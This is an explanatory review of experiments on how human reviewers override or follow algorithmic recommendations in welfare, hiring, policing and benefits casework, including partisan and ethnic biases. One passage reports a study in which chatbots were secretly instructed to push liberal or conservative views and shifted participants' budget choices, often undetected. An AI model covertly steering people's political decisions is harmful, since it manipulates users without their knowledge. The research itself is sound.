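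Participants could not look for more information in either situation, whereas a caseworker could open Carol Dunne's scanned payslip. The experiments therefore test how well people check an algorithm against a rule, but not how well they find information the algorithm lacked, which is probably the best reason for having a reviewer. The results apply most directly to offices where the reviewer sees only the fields the program uses and decides within a minute or two.

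The participants were also not caseworkers. Someone who has applied a benefits rule for ten years should misread it less often than someone who learned it a few minutes ago. A caseworker may also have to justify an override to a supervisor, which makes it riskier to act on a personal preference. But professional experience may not remove the problem. Gaudeul, a researcher at the European Commission, and colleagues found that overseers working in personnel and banking overrode a fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences, and that a discriminatory AI also influenced them.

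Low stakes could push the results in either direction. Participants who think their decisions won't affect a real family may not bother to check, or may use the task to express an opinion about immigration. But a caseworker facing a real claimant may feel sympathy or suspicion much more strongly than someone reading a made-up profile. Paying for accuracy had a modest effect, which is some evidence that carelessness wasn't the whole explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the payment, which the abstracts don't give.

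In another respect, a short experiment may make review look better than it would be in practice. An experimenter who gives each person only 20 cases has to include enough wrong recommendations for people to see some. If the algorithm were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, about two-thirds of participants would never see an error. But reviewers can more easily improve on an algorithm that makes more errors. Participants also don't have time to get bored or stop checking, as a caseworker might after months of accepting correct recommendations.

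Both abstracts compare reviewed decisions with those of the algorithm alone, so the comparison can't show whether the same people would have done better or worse without an algorithm. Dores Cruz and colleagues conclude only that human review is not a "silver-bullet solution across settings", and they call for research into when and how it reduces errors.

### Overruling another person's idea of fairness

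Reviewers might reject an algorithm's award because they dislike the result or because they dislike having a machine decide. Damiano Paoli of the University of Bologna designed two experiments to separate these motives. The experiments are about dividing money between two workers, so no eligibility rule determines the right answer.

Paoli registered the earlier trial as *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (2025). Workers recruited online did a task for money, and the researcher paired them at random. One worker in each pair received an extra reward, either for performing better or by luck. A "spectator" who knew whether the reward came from performance or luck could then redistribute the money. Some spectators were people and the others were ChatGPT-4.1, and both received the same instructions and information.

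A week later, the human spectators returned to review other spectators' decisions. The planned sample was 300, matched to the US population by sex, age and political affiliation. Reviewers saw how a spectator had divided six units of money, from 6–0 to 3–3, and whether the spectator was a person or an AI. They did not see whether the extra reward came from merit or luck. They could accept the division, or pay a small fee to find out and then change the division. Each reviewer considered four divisions from each kind of spectator, and one decision, chosen at random, determined real payments.

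Paoli tested two reasons why people might overrule an AI more often. The first is a "black-box effect". A reviewer who sees a 6–0 split has to guess whether the spectator left it unchanged because the richer worker had earned the money, and that guess is harder if the reviewer doesn't know how an AI decides what is fair. The second is "intrinsic AI aversion", a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's judgement even when its reasoning isn't in doubt. To measure the guesses, Paoli paid participants for accurately estimating how likely each division was to be based on merit.

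Paoli, in *Working Papers*, reports neither effect. Participants intervened no more often against the AI than against people, and their interventions depended on how unfair they expected the outcome to be if they left it alone. A reviewer might think, for example, that workers should keep what they earn but share what they win by luck. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the richer worker earned the money, this reviewer expects a 6–0 split to leave an average of 0.6 units in the wrong hands, because there is a 20 per cent chance that 3 units should move. A 4–2 split is wrong for this reviewer either way, by 2 units if the money was earned and by 1 if it was luck. The reviewer therefore has more reason to pay the fee to change the 4–2 split, even though it looks less extreme.

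Reviewers intervened in 32.6 per cent of cases, a figure Paoli used to plan the later trial. In the rest, they accepted a division without learning why one worker had started with more. Some of those acceptances were sensible, since a person who always favours equal shares gains nothing by investigating a 3–3 split. But reviewers left easily obtained information unused.

The finding of no AI aversion is stronger evidence against a large difference than against a small one. In the plan for the later trial, Paoli calculated that 300 reviewers making eight decisions each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points. The earlier trial had the same planned size, so it could easily have missed a gap of 2 or 3 points. *Putting a human in the loop*, the journal article on the prediction experiment described above, reports that participants followed algorithmic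 recommendations more closely than nearly identical human ones. But people may be more willing to defer to a machine on predictions, which have right answers, than on what is fair.

Paoli concludes that people are unlikely to scrutinise AI decisions of this kind too much, but may scrutinise them too little when the AI is biased or mistaken. If the result also holds for partisan overrides of welfare decisions, a reviewer who wants immigrants to receive less would overrule a colleague's generous award about as readily as an algorithm's.

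The later trial, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026), tells reviewers whether the extra reward came from merit or luck, so they don't have to guess. The sum is now $4, and the spectator either leaves it all with one worker or gives each worker $2. A reviewer can switch to the other division for a fee of 30 cents. The planned sample is 600 workers, 300 AI agents as spectators, and 300 people who act first as spectators and then as reviewers in the same session. Any difference in how reviewers treat human and AI decisions should then reflect whether they defer more or less to an AI than to a person because it is an AI. The registry, last updated in August 2026, lists the trial as still in development, with an end date of March 2027 and no results.

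Paoli will classify participants' views of fairness by the decisions they make as spectators. Egalitarians split the money whether or not luck decided who got it, meritocrats split it only when luck did, and libertarians leave it alone. If reviewers ignored the fee and acted on the same views, they would intervene as follows.

| Reviewer's view | Merit, $4–$0 | Merit, $2–$2 | Luck, $4–$0 | Luck, $2–$2 |
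|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Change | Accept | Change | Accept |
| Meritocratic | Accept | Change | Change | Accept |
| Libertarian | Accept | Change | Accept | Change |

All three would override half of the decisions, although the egalitarian and the libertarian would disagree about every decision. The trial can distinguish them because it records what each person considers fair, and one of its planned measures is how often the final division differs from the reviewer's own ideal. Party membership is a much less precise indicator of that ideal, because Democrats and Republicans each disagree among themselves about who deserves help.

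### Is a partisan override a mistake?

A reviewer might approve support for an immigrant who earns $1,600 a month, even though the limit is $1,500 and the algorithm correctly recommended refusal. The reviewer may have misread the limit. Or the reviewer may have wanted to pay, searched the payslips for income to exclude, and sincerely concluded that an ordinary bonus was back pay. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and the conference abstract on the three experiments gives it as a reason to doubt human oversight. A third possibility is that the reviewer knows the claimant is over the limit and thinks the limit is unjust.

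Reviewers can make the same wrongful award for different reasons, which an error count doesn't distinguish. An agency that wants to prevent these awards has to address each reason separately. Clearer instructions would help a reviewer who misread the limit, and a second opinion might help one who talked himself into paying, but neither would do much about a reviewer who understands the rule and rejects it.

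An experimenter could identify deliberate refusals by separately asking participants what the rule requires and paying them for a correct answer. Someone who answers correctly and then decides the case differently is refusing to apply the rule. A bonus for correct decisions is less informative because it can make people read more carefully as well as making refusal more expensive. Either effect could explain the improvement that Dores Cruz and colleagues found.

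In the Bologna trial, reviewers gave up some of their own money to change outcomes they thought were unfair to strangers, so carelessness can't explain every override based on values. But Paoli had asked them to use their own judgement and gave them no rule to follow. They might follow a rule they disliked if their job required it.

There is a good case for counting a deliberate refusal as an error when the law sets the criteria. Legislators decided who qualifies, and a caseworker's authority to correct an algorithm doesn't include authority to change that decision. Otherwise two people with identical earnings would get different decisions because different caseworkers handled their files. Excusing overrides in favour of immigrants also raises the question of whether to excuse a caseworker who refuses eligible immigrants on equally sincere grounds.

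The main objection is that accuracy is only one reason to have a human reviewer. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc cites work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who identify eight roles that people may play in such systems. One is to make a system more resilient, for example by limiting the harm from bad outcomes. A caseworker might be filling this role when they pay a family slightly over the limit because the family is about to lose its home. The award would still count as wrongful under the formula, so an agency that values this role should explicitly allow staff to make exceptions and should count those cases separately. This would not justify making exceptions for only one group, since a local family about to lose its home is in just as much trouble.

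The objection has more force in the laboratory, because participants don't hold public office and no legislature passed the experimenters' rule. Some may reasonably have felt free to say what they thought the answer should be. Their "errors" are still departures from the researchers' standard, and they show what happens when that standard conflicts with a reviewer's politics. But they aren't evidence that the same people would break the law at work.

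For some welfare decisions, such as how many hours of home care to award, the law sets no single right answer. Researchers can still test whether reviewers favor one group by giving them files that differ only in whether the claimant is a local or an immigrant. If reviewers systematically award more hours to locals, the difference can't be due to need.

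## How political views and group preferences affect overrides

Reviewers' political views about a claimant's group, or about the source of a recommendation, can affect whether they override it. Reviewers who think immigrants get too much support may need little evidence to overrule an award to an immigrant but a great deal to overrule a refusal. Reviewers may also discount a recommendation because it seems to come from the other political camp, whoever the claimant is. For example, a caseworker might distrust an algorithm because a government she voted against bought it.

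A reviewer may override a refusal out of sympathy for the claimant or distrust of the algorithm. Suppose a reviewer reads a file and thinks the claimant is 60 per cent likely to qualify, and the algorithm then recommends refusal. If the reviewer believes that the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to what is in the file, the chance that the claimant qualifies drops to about 27 per cent. A reviewer who considers wrongful denials and wrongful awards equally bad will refuse. A more sympathetic reviewer, who considers a wrongful denial three times as bad, will override, because they award the benefit whenever the chance is above 25 per cent. But a reviewer with no special sympathy would also override if they believed the algorithm was right only 55 per cent of the time, because its recommendation would then lower the chance only to 55 per cent.

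Experimenters can separate reactions to the claimant from trust in the source of the advice by changing one thing at a time. If they change only the claimant's name, any difference comes from how people react to the claimant. If they change only who seems to have produced the advice, any difference comes from trust in the source. Comparing Democrats with Republicans doesn't separate the two effects, because it changes neither the claimant nor the apparent source.

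### A low score and a Moroccan surname

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report experiments in the Netherlands in which participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the evaluations were positive, mixed and negative. The experiments varied both the source of the score and the teachers' names.

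The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the negative evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

Few people followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent did so when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that people showed no automation bias, by which they mean deferring to a machine more than to a human expert.

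That is a narrower test than whether people follow an algorithm against good evidence. Someone who dismisses a well-regarded teacher because an algorithm gave the teacher a score of 4 might be showing automation bias, even if a consultant's score of 4 would have had the same effect. Still, participants showed little deference of any kind. Across the two experiments, 11 per cent of the people who saw an algorithm's score appeared to follow it, while 9 per cent dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of the 11 per cent may therefore have been choosing carelessly.

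Following the score would not necessarily have been a mistake. A prediction that is right 95 per cent of the time is probably better evidence than a paragraph from the personnel office. The task had no right answer, so it can't show how many errors people corrected or added.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw three typical Dutch surnames, while for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered the 792 participants of Dutch descent, who dismissed her in 12.3 per cent of cases when she had the Moroccan surname and in 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one.

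| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Algorithm's score, Dutch surname | Algorithm's score, Moroccan surname | Consultants' score, Dutch surname | Consultants' score, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, March 2020 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The evidence for this gap among citizens is fairly weak. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted its direction, and a test that counts only gaps in that direction gives a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The standard test, which allows for a gap in either direction, gives 0.083.

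They had also expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, since a neutral-looking number can give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. If anything, the bias was smaller with an algorithm. The surname changed the dismissal rate by 6.7 percentage points when the score came from consultants but only 1 point when it came from an algorithm. Chance could easily explain that contrast, so it doesn't show that algorithms reduce prejudice. But the overall result provides very little evidence about algorithms in particular. Among the people who saw an algorithm's score, there were 22 dismissals out of 189 with the Moroccan surname and 23 out of 216 with the Dutch one.

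It is also hard to call this selective adherence because every participant saw a low score for Ms El Amrani, so we cannot know how many would have dismissed her without it. Some people may have trusted the score more because it fitted a stereotype, and others may have preferred to keep the teachers with Dutch names regardless of her score.

### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

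The third experiment used a panel of 1,345 Dutch civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. It took place a few weeks after the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities, using an algorithm that took nationality into account, wrongly accused many families of fraud.

The civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. They dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 4.8 per cent of cases when an algorithm had produced the score, and in 8.6 per cent when consultants had. They were also less likely to dismiss her when she had the Moroccan surname (5.0 per cent) than when she did not (8.3 per cent). The bias therefore reversed in this group, and the statistical evidence for the reversal is stronger than for the original result (p = 0.02 on the standard test).

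Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms, and there is some support for this. A third of the participants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used them, the algorithm's score had about as much influence as the consultants' score. These results help to explain the distrust of algorithms, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the surname, because people could have heard about the discrimination without knowing that an algorithm was involved.

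Other explanations are possible:

- Civil servants may be less prejudiced than other citizens because of their training. This would explain a gap of zero, but not one in favour of the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also point to a good deal of research that documents discrimination by officials.
- The participants may have noticed the name and given the respectable answer. The panel was linked to the government, and though the researchers promised anonymity, not everyone will have believed them.
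- The groups differed in other ways. The civil servants were 55 years old on average, and 72 per cent were men. Neither age nor sex made a detectable difference to how citizens responded to the surname, however.
- The civil servants saw only the version of the task in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best evaluation. This made her harder to dismiss whatever her name was, so it could explain fewer dismissals overall, but not the reversal.
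- The result among citizens may have been a fluke.

Greater awareness and a wish to look fair are the best explanations for the reversal. A scandal encourages both, so they are hard to separate, but they have different implications for casework. An official who has become more careful will treat someone named El Amrani fairly even when no one is watching, while one who wants to look fair may not. The experiment can't establish that the scandal caused either, because the researchers did not give the task to civil servants before it or to citizens afterwards.

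### Professionals with a "fair" or a "generic" algorithm

In the school board task, each person made one decision, with no money at stake. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested repeated choices with real payments in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers, who work with the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

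The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who served as the "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. The researchers also lent each applicant 100 units, worth €4.30, tripled the loan, and let the applicant choose how much to repay. They then trained algorithms to predict how well an applicant would do at the sums or how much the applicant would repay.

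The "fair" algorithms used age, education, income and the score from an interview questionnaire. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times, with or without one of the algorithms. Personnel staff earned more if the applicant they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned whatever the applicant they chose had repaid.

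The professionals followed the generic algorithm as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. But they didn't rely much on either. They chose the applicant with the much better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 50. Such low reliance left little room for a difference between the two algorithms.

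Even this small influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without an algorithm, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair algorithm and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic algorithm also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair algorithm did not remove the nationality bias, which is understandable because it gave no grade for nationality and left the professionals to apply their own views.

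Their overrides also cost them money, according to the full account of the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

| Average result | No algorithm | With fair algorithm | If they had followed it | With generic algorithm | If they had followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
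| Sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better with an algorithm than without one, and without one they did about as well as picking applicants at random. The table probably overstates how well the algorithms perform, because they were trained on the same 528 people they then scored and would likely do less well with new applicants. The generic algorithm's higher earnings also came from using gender and nationality, so a professional who overrode it to avoid discriminating may have made a defensible choice, even though it reduced earnings.

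### Following advice and agreeing with it

Before making their choices, the professionals said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues turned the answers about nationality into a scale. It ran from people who preferred Germans and thought nationality highly important to people who felt the same about Italians, with those who thought nationality irrelevant in the middle. On average, both German and Italian professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality.

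People's preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair algorithm, the generic one or none. The results therefore don't support the common worry that algorithms amplify such preferences because reviewers accept advice that suits them and ignore the rest. They also don't support the worry that a fair algorithm could help people discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate baseline from which to favour their own group.

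In an invented example, two recruiters each look at 100 evenly matched pairs of candidates, one German and one Italian. Anna prefers Germans and Bruno prefers Italians.

| Germans chosen out of 100 | Anna | Bruno | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| Algorithm favours Germans and moves both equally | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Algorithm favours Germans and amplifies preferences | 64 | 46 | 18 |

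The experiment found the pattern in the middle row. The algorithm shifted everyone's decisions in the direction of its bias, and people's own preferences added to that effect. Those preferences remained at full strength when the algorithm was fair, so they can still do harm. The results suggest that a reasonable first estimate of discrimination with an algorithm is the discrimination without one plus the algorithm's bias.

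In the middle row, Anna agrees with the algorithm 60 times and Bruno 50 times, but the algorithm changed four decisions for each of them. Anna agrees more often because she would have chosen more Germans anyway, so the difference doesn't show that she follows the algorithm more readily because it suits her. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic algorithm more often when it shared their preferences. That result could occur even if the algorithm influenced all of them equally.

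A higher rate of agreement is therefore not evidence of selective adherence unless it is compared with decisions made without advice. Two 2019 experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen included this comparison. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and relied on an algorithm's risk score more when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. The European experiment did not find this kind of amplification. One possible reason is that stereotypes about race and crime in the United States are much stronger than any stereotypes German bankers hold about Italians. The European experiment may also have been too imprecise to detect a small amount of amplification, because it measured preferences on a coarse scale.

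The same problem affects a well-known experiment with police officers. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock algorithm predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would normally choose. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually flee in fast cars by the motorway. The algorithm recommended either the usual place or the other one, at random.

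Officers trusted advice 0.38 points more, on a scale of 1 to 7, when it matched normal police judgement. The researchers varied the advice at random, so the extra trust can be attributed to the match. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, but the correlation is modest and trust may not be the cause. Even if it is, an extra 0.38 points would raise the chance of following the advice from, say, 50 to 52 per cent.

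The paper's title claims confirmation bias, though an officer who knows that robbers take the motorway has a good reason to doubt a program that recommends a quiet road. Selten and colleagues had included a group who received no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it did not test any of the hypotheses they had registered. That group could have helped show whether the advice changed anybody's mind or whether officers went where they would have gone anyway. The experiment did not concern politics, but it does support the more general point that people who override advice because it conflicts with their beliefs will correct some faulty recommendations and resist some good ones, depending on whether their beliefs are right.

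### Trusting a source that seems to share one's politics

In the experiments so far, people reacted to the claimant or to the content of the advice. Wingen, Altenmüller and Dorrough tested whether people also react to the apparent politics of the computer program giving the advice. Their four studies, with 1,752 participants, appear in the EASP meeting programme.

In the first study, 499 Americans trusted a language model more if they thought its political views were similar to their own, but this was only a correlation. In the second, the researchers varied the ideology they attributed to the model, and the 493 participants trusted it more when that ideology fitted their own. The third study, with another 499 participants, varied the similarity directly and found that it increased trust and willingness to rely on the model's recommendations. A fourth study, with 261 German students, replicated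 the main findings of the third. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

*When AI is (not) in your camp*, a preprint on the same idea, reports five studies with 3,293 participants in the two countries. It closely resembles the conference abstract and may be a longer version of the same project, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The effect may extend beyond machines. *Explaining polarized trust in scientists* (Altenmuller, 2024) proposes that people trust scientists more when they think the scientists share their politics.

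These studies show that political similarity increases trust, but not how much it would affect welfare decisions. Saying one is willing to rely on a chatbot is different from refusing a claim because it recommended refusal. Benefits software also doesn't usually have a political label, so reviewers would have to infer its politics from who commissioned it or what it recommends. A caseworker who objects to its recommendations to refuse one immigrant after another might decide that it is conservative and start to discount all its advice, including sound advice about locals.

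People can also be influenced by a program whose politics they oppose. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among welfare, education, public safety and veterans' services. Participants then discussed their plan with a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and submitted a final version. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.

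Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut welfare's share of the budget by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised it by 3.4. Fisher and colleagues compared these changes with those of people who had used the neutral chatbot, and both differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08 and 0.06). Several shifts in other parts of the budget, such as education, were clearer.

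This is compatible with the finding that people distrust a model from the other camp, because Fisher and colleagues concealed the chatbot's politics, and only 54 per cent of the people who had a biased one recognised the bias. Those who did were not detectably less influenced, though the sample was too small to rule out some difference. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative one, for example, talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. A language model that summarises case files could similarly influence a caseworker by emphasising a claimant's missed appointments instead of her children, without making a recommendation that the caseworker could reject.

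However, budgets are a matter of political choice, so a mayor who changes her mind about one after a conversation has not made an error. A reviewer applying an eligibility rule has less discretion, so the experiment is better evidence about judgment calls than about factual checks, such as whether someone's income is under $1,500.

### Officials' preferences without an algorithm

Officials' overrides may treat groups differently because the officials already did so without an algorithm. The European experiment provides some evidence of this. Professionals who worked without an algorithm were less likely to choose an applicant from the other country, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that this remained true after they accounted for the preferences people had stated beforehand. They take this as a sign that some of the bias is unconscious, but some people may have known about their bias and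 preferred not to admit it.

People's decisions at work can reflect their employer's preferences as well as their own. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they decide at work. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. Similarly, a caseworker in an office that prioritizes catching fraud might refuse more claims than she would on her own, so her politics would poorly predict her overrides.

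Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite several studies of discrimination by public officials, including one by Assouline, Gilad and Bloom on implicit prejudice against welfare claimants from minorities. This work is closer to the setting of a benefits office than research on hiring or school boards. But prejudice differs from ideology, since a caseworker can want benefits cut for everyone regardless of where they were born, or vote for generous benefits and still be quicker to suspect a claimant with a foreign name.

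To link officials' decisions to their political views, researchers need to know those views and be sure that liberal and conservative officials receive similar claims. Otherwise, conservative officials may refuse more people only because they work in districts where fewer applicants qualify. An office that gives each new claim to the next available caseworker assigns claims almost at random. If liberal and conservative caseworkers in that office refuse claims at different rates, differences in the claims are unlikely to be the reason.

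### What a difference between parties can show

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a political party, so any difference between Democrats and Republicans is a correlation. The other findings vary in how strongly they support causal claims.

| Finding | What the researchers varied at random | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens dismissed a low-scoring teacher more often if she had a Moroccan surname (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | The surname | A preference between groups, on fairly weak statistical evidence |
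| Civil servants did the opposite (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | The surname | A response to the group, for reasons that remain unclear |
| Professionals' stated preferences predicted their choices (Gaudeul and colleagues) | The algorithm, but not the preferences | A correlation with preferences that people stated beforehand |
| People trusted a language model more if it seemed to share their politics (EASP) | The model's apparent politics | An effect on trust, but not yet on welfare decisions |
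| Democrats and Republicans showed different biases in welfare awards (Dores Cruz and colleagues) | Not the party | A correlation with party |

Party affiliation can be a proxy for many things besides views about who deserves help. Democrats and Republicans differ in age, education and religion, and perhaps in how they feel about algorithms. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* describes experiments in which people judged a program's suggestions for films, music and recipes. If conservatives were also more receptive to algorithmic recommendations about welfare, Republicans would override less often than Democrats even if both had identical views about immigrants.

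The partisan result would be much stronger evidence of preference if the gap between parties depended on the claimant. Suppose Democrats overturn 6 per cent of correct awards whether the claimant is a local or an immigrant, while Republicans overturn 6 per cent for locals and 12 per cent for immigrants. A general distrust of algorithms would have made Republicans overturn more awards to locals too. Party is still an imprecise guide to what people think, so it would be better to ask reviewers about immigration before they see any cases.

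## Experiments with caseworkers and other professionals

Someone who has worked with benefit rules for years may catch mistakes that a member of the public would miss. In three experiments from 2026, professionals did tasks taken from their own jobs or similar to those they do at work.

### Food-stamp rules with good and bad advice

Nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles help people apply for food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program) and many other benefits. They advise clients, while government staff decide the claims. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gave 125 of these caseworkers a test of 45 multiple-choice questions on California's rules. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and whether they are disabled.

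The questions were hard because the researchers based them on errors that government staff often make. At least two specialists in auditing food-stamp cases confirmed each answer. The 31 caseworkers who worked without a chatbot averaged 49 per cent, compared with the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Language models had written the suggestions beforehand. The researchers set how many wrong ones each caseworker would see, from none to 21, which fixed the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent. For each wrong suggestion, they used the most plausible wrong one the models had produced.

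| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% | – |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% | 6 points |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% | 13 points |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% | 22 points |

In all three groups, caseworkers were more accurate than their unaided colleagues but less accurate than the suggestions they saw. Over 45 questions, an unaided caseworker made about 23 mistakes. One with a high-accuracy chatbot made about 11, but would have made only one by copying every suggestion. The drop from 23 to 11 is a good reason to give caseworkers the chatbot. But agencies usually defend human review as a check on the machine, and these caseworkers' answers contained about ten more mistakes than the chatbot's suggestions.

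Caseworkers with the high-accuracy chatbots rejected more than a fifth of the correct suggestions. The break-even rate for a chatbot this accurate is only about 2 per cent, even if the reviewer catches every mistake.

### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and others saw a wrong one. These questions were harder than the rest, and unaided caseworkers got 38 per cent of them right. Correct suggestions raised this figure to 73 per cent, while wrong ones cut it to roughly half the unaided rate. In the formula's terms, caseworkers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and replaced 27 per cent of the correct ones with wrong answers. At those rates, they would be more accurate than the chatbot only if it was wrong on nearly six questions in ten.

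On easy questions, which unaided caseworkers answered correctly about three-quarters of the time, a wrong chatbot suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. This is automation bias, since many of these people would have known the answer without the suggestion. The size of the drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Gosciak and colleagues also defined "easy" by how well the 31 unaided caseworkers had done, so some questions may have looked easy partly by luck. The same caution applies to the hard questions, where a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 per cent.

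With the best chatbots, caseworkers were less accurate than the suggestions they received, and they improved little as the suggestions got better. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Between the medium and high groups, the suggestions improved by 11 points but the caseworkers by only 3. The gap was widest on hard questions. Caseworkers did no better than guessing on these without help, and they still got 35 per cent wrong when every suggestion was correct.

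The caseworkers almost stopped improving once the chatbot's accuracy reached about 80 per cent. A real chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles scored 85 per cent on the study's questions. It used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than today's, so a current chatbot would probably score well above 80 per cent.

Gosciak and colleagues think the cause is a lack of trust, but the caseworkers estimated that 76 per cent of the suggestions were correct. People who believe that should accept a suggestion whenever they have no idea of the answer. Perhaps the caseworkers thought they knew the answers, since someone who is sure that a deduction applies will see little reason to accept a chatbot's different answer. Testing this would require asking caseworkers how sure they were of each answer.

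Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found a similar problem among radiologists, whose average performance improved with contextual information but not with AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also made the double-counting mistake described earlier, treating the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

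### Could the caseworkers tell a good chatbot from a bad one?

Caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also agreed with good and bad chatbots at about the same rate throughout the test. Some tended to agree more than others, but the quality of the advice made no detectable difference to how often either group agreed.

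Caseworkers who thought highly of their chatbot scored better, but not necessarily because they were better judges. Without help, caseworkers scored so low that following almost any of these chatbots would have raised their scores.

This helps explain how the same group could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. They were poor at telling the chatbot's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones, so urging them to trust it more would lead them to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones.

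Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause. More than a third of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed. The suggestions also made little difference to how long people took, which was typically just under 40 seconds a question.

The test may understate what caseworkers can do in their jobs. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and the caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they met day to day. At work they could open the policy manual, and Nava's real chatbot quotes the relevant policy, unlike the suggestions in the experiment. But a caseworker with a client waiting may not have time to read the policy.

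### Drafting questions for unemployment claims in Colorado

An unemployment adjudicator decides whether someone lost a job through no fault of their own. If the claimant and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both, a step known as fact-finding. Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department on a tool for this step, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026).

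The tool has two parts. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among these or types an instruction, and a second model drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems, so the researchers trained small open models, with 8 billion parameters, on questions written by experienced adjudicators. These models are much less capable than today's best models.

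Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. The agency chose them based on interest, availability and managers' preferences, so they were not a random sample. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. The researchers compared the drafts from each condition with drafts that the tool produced on its own and with the questions that the agency had actually sent when it first handled the claims.

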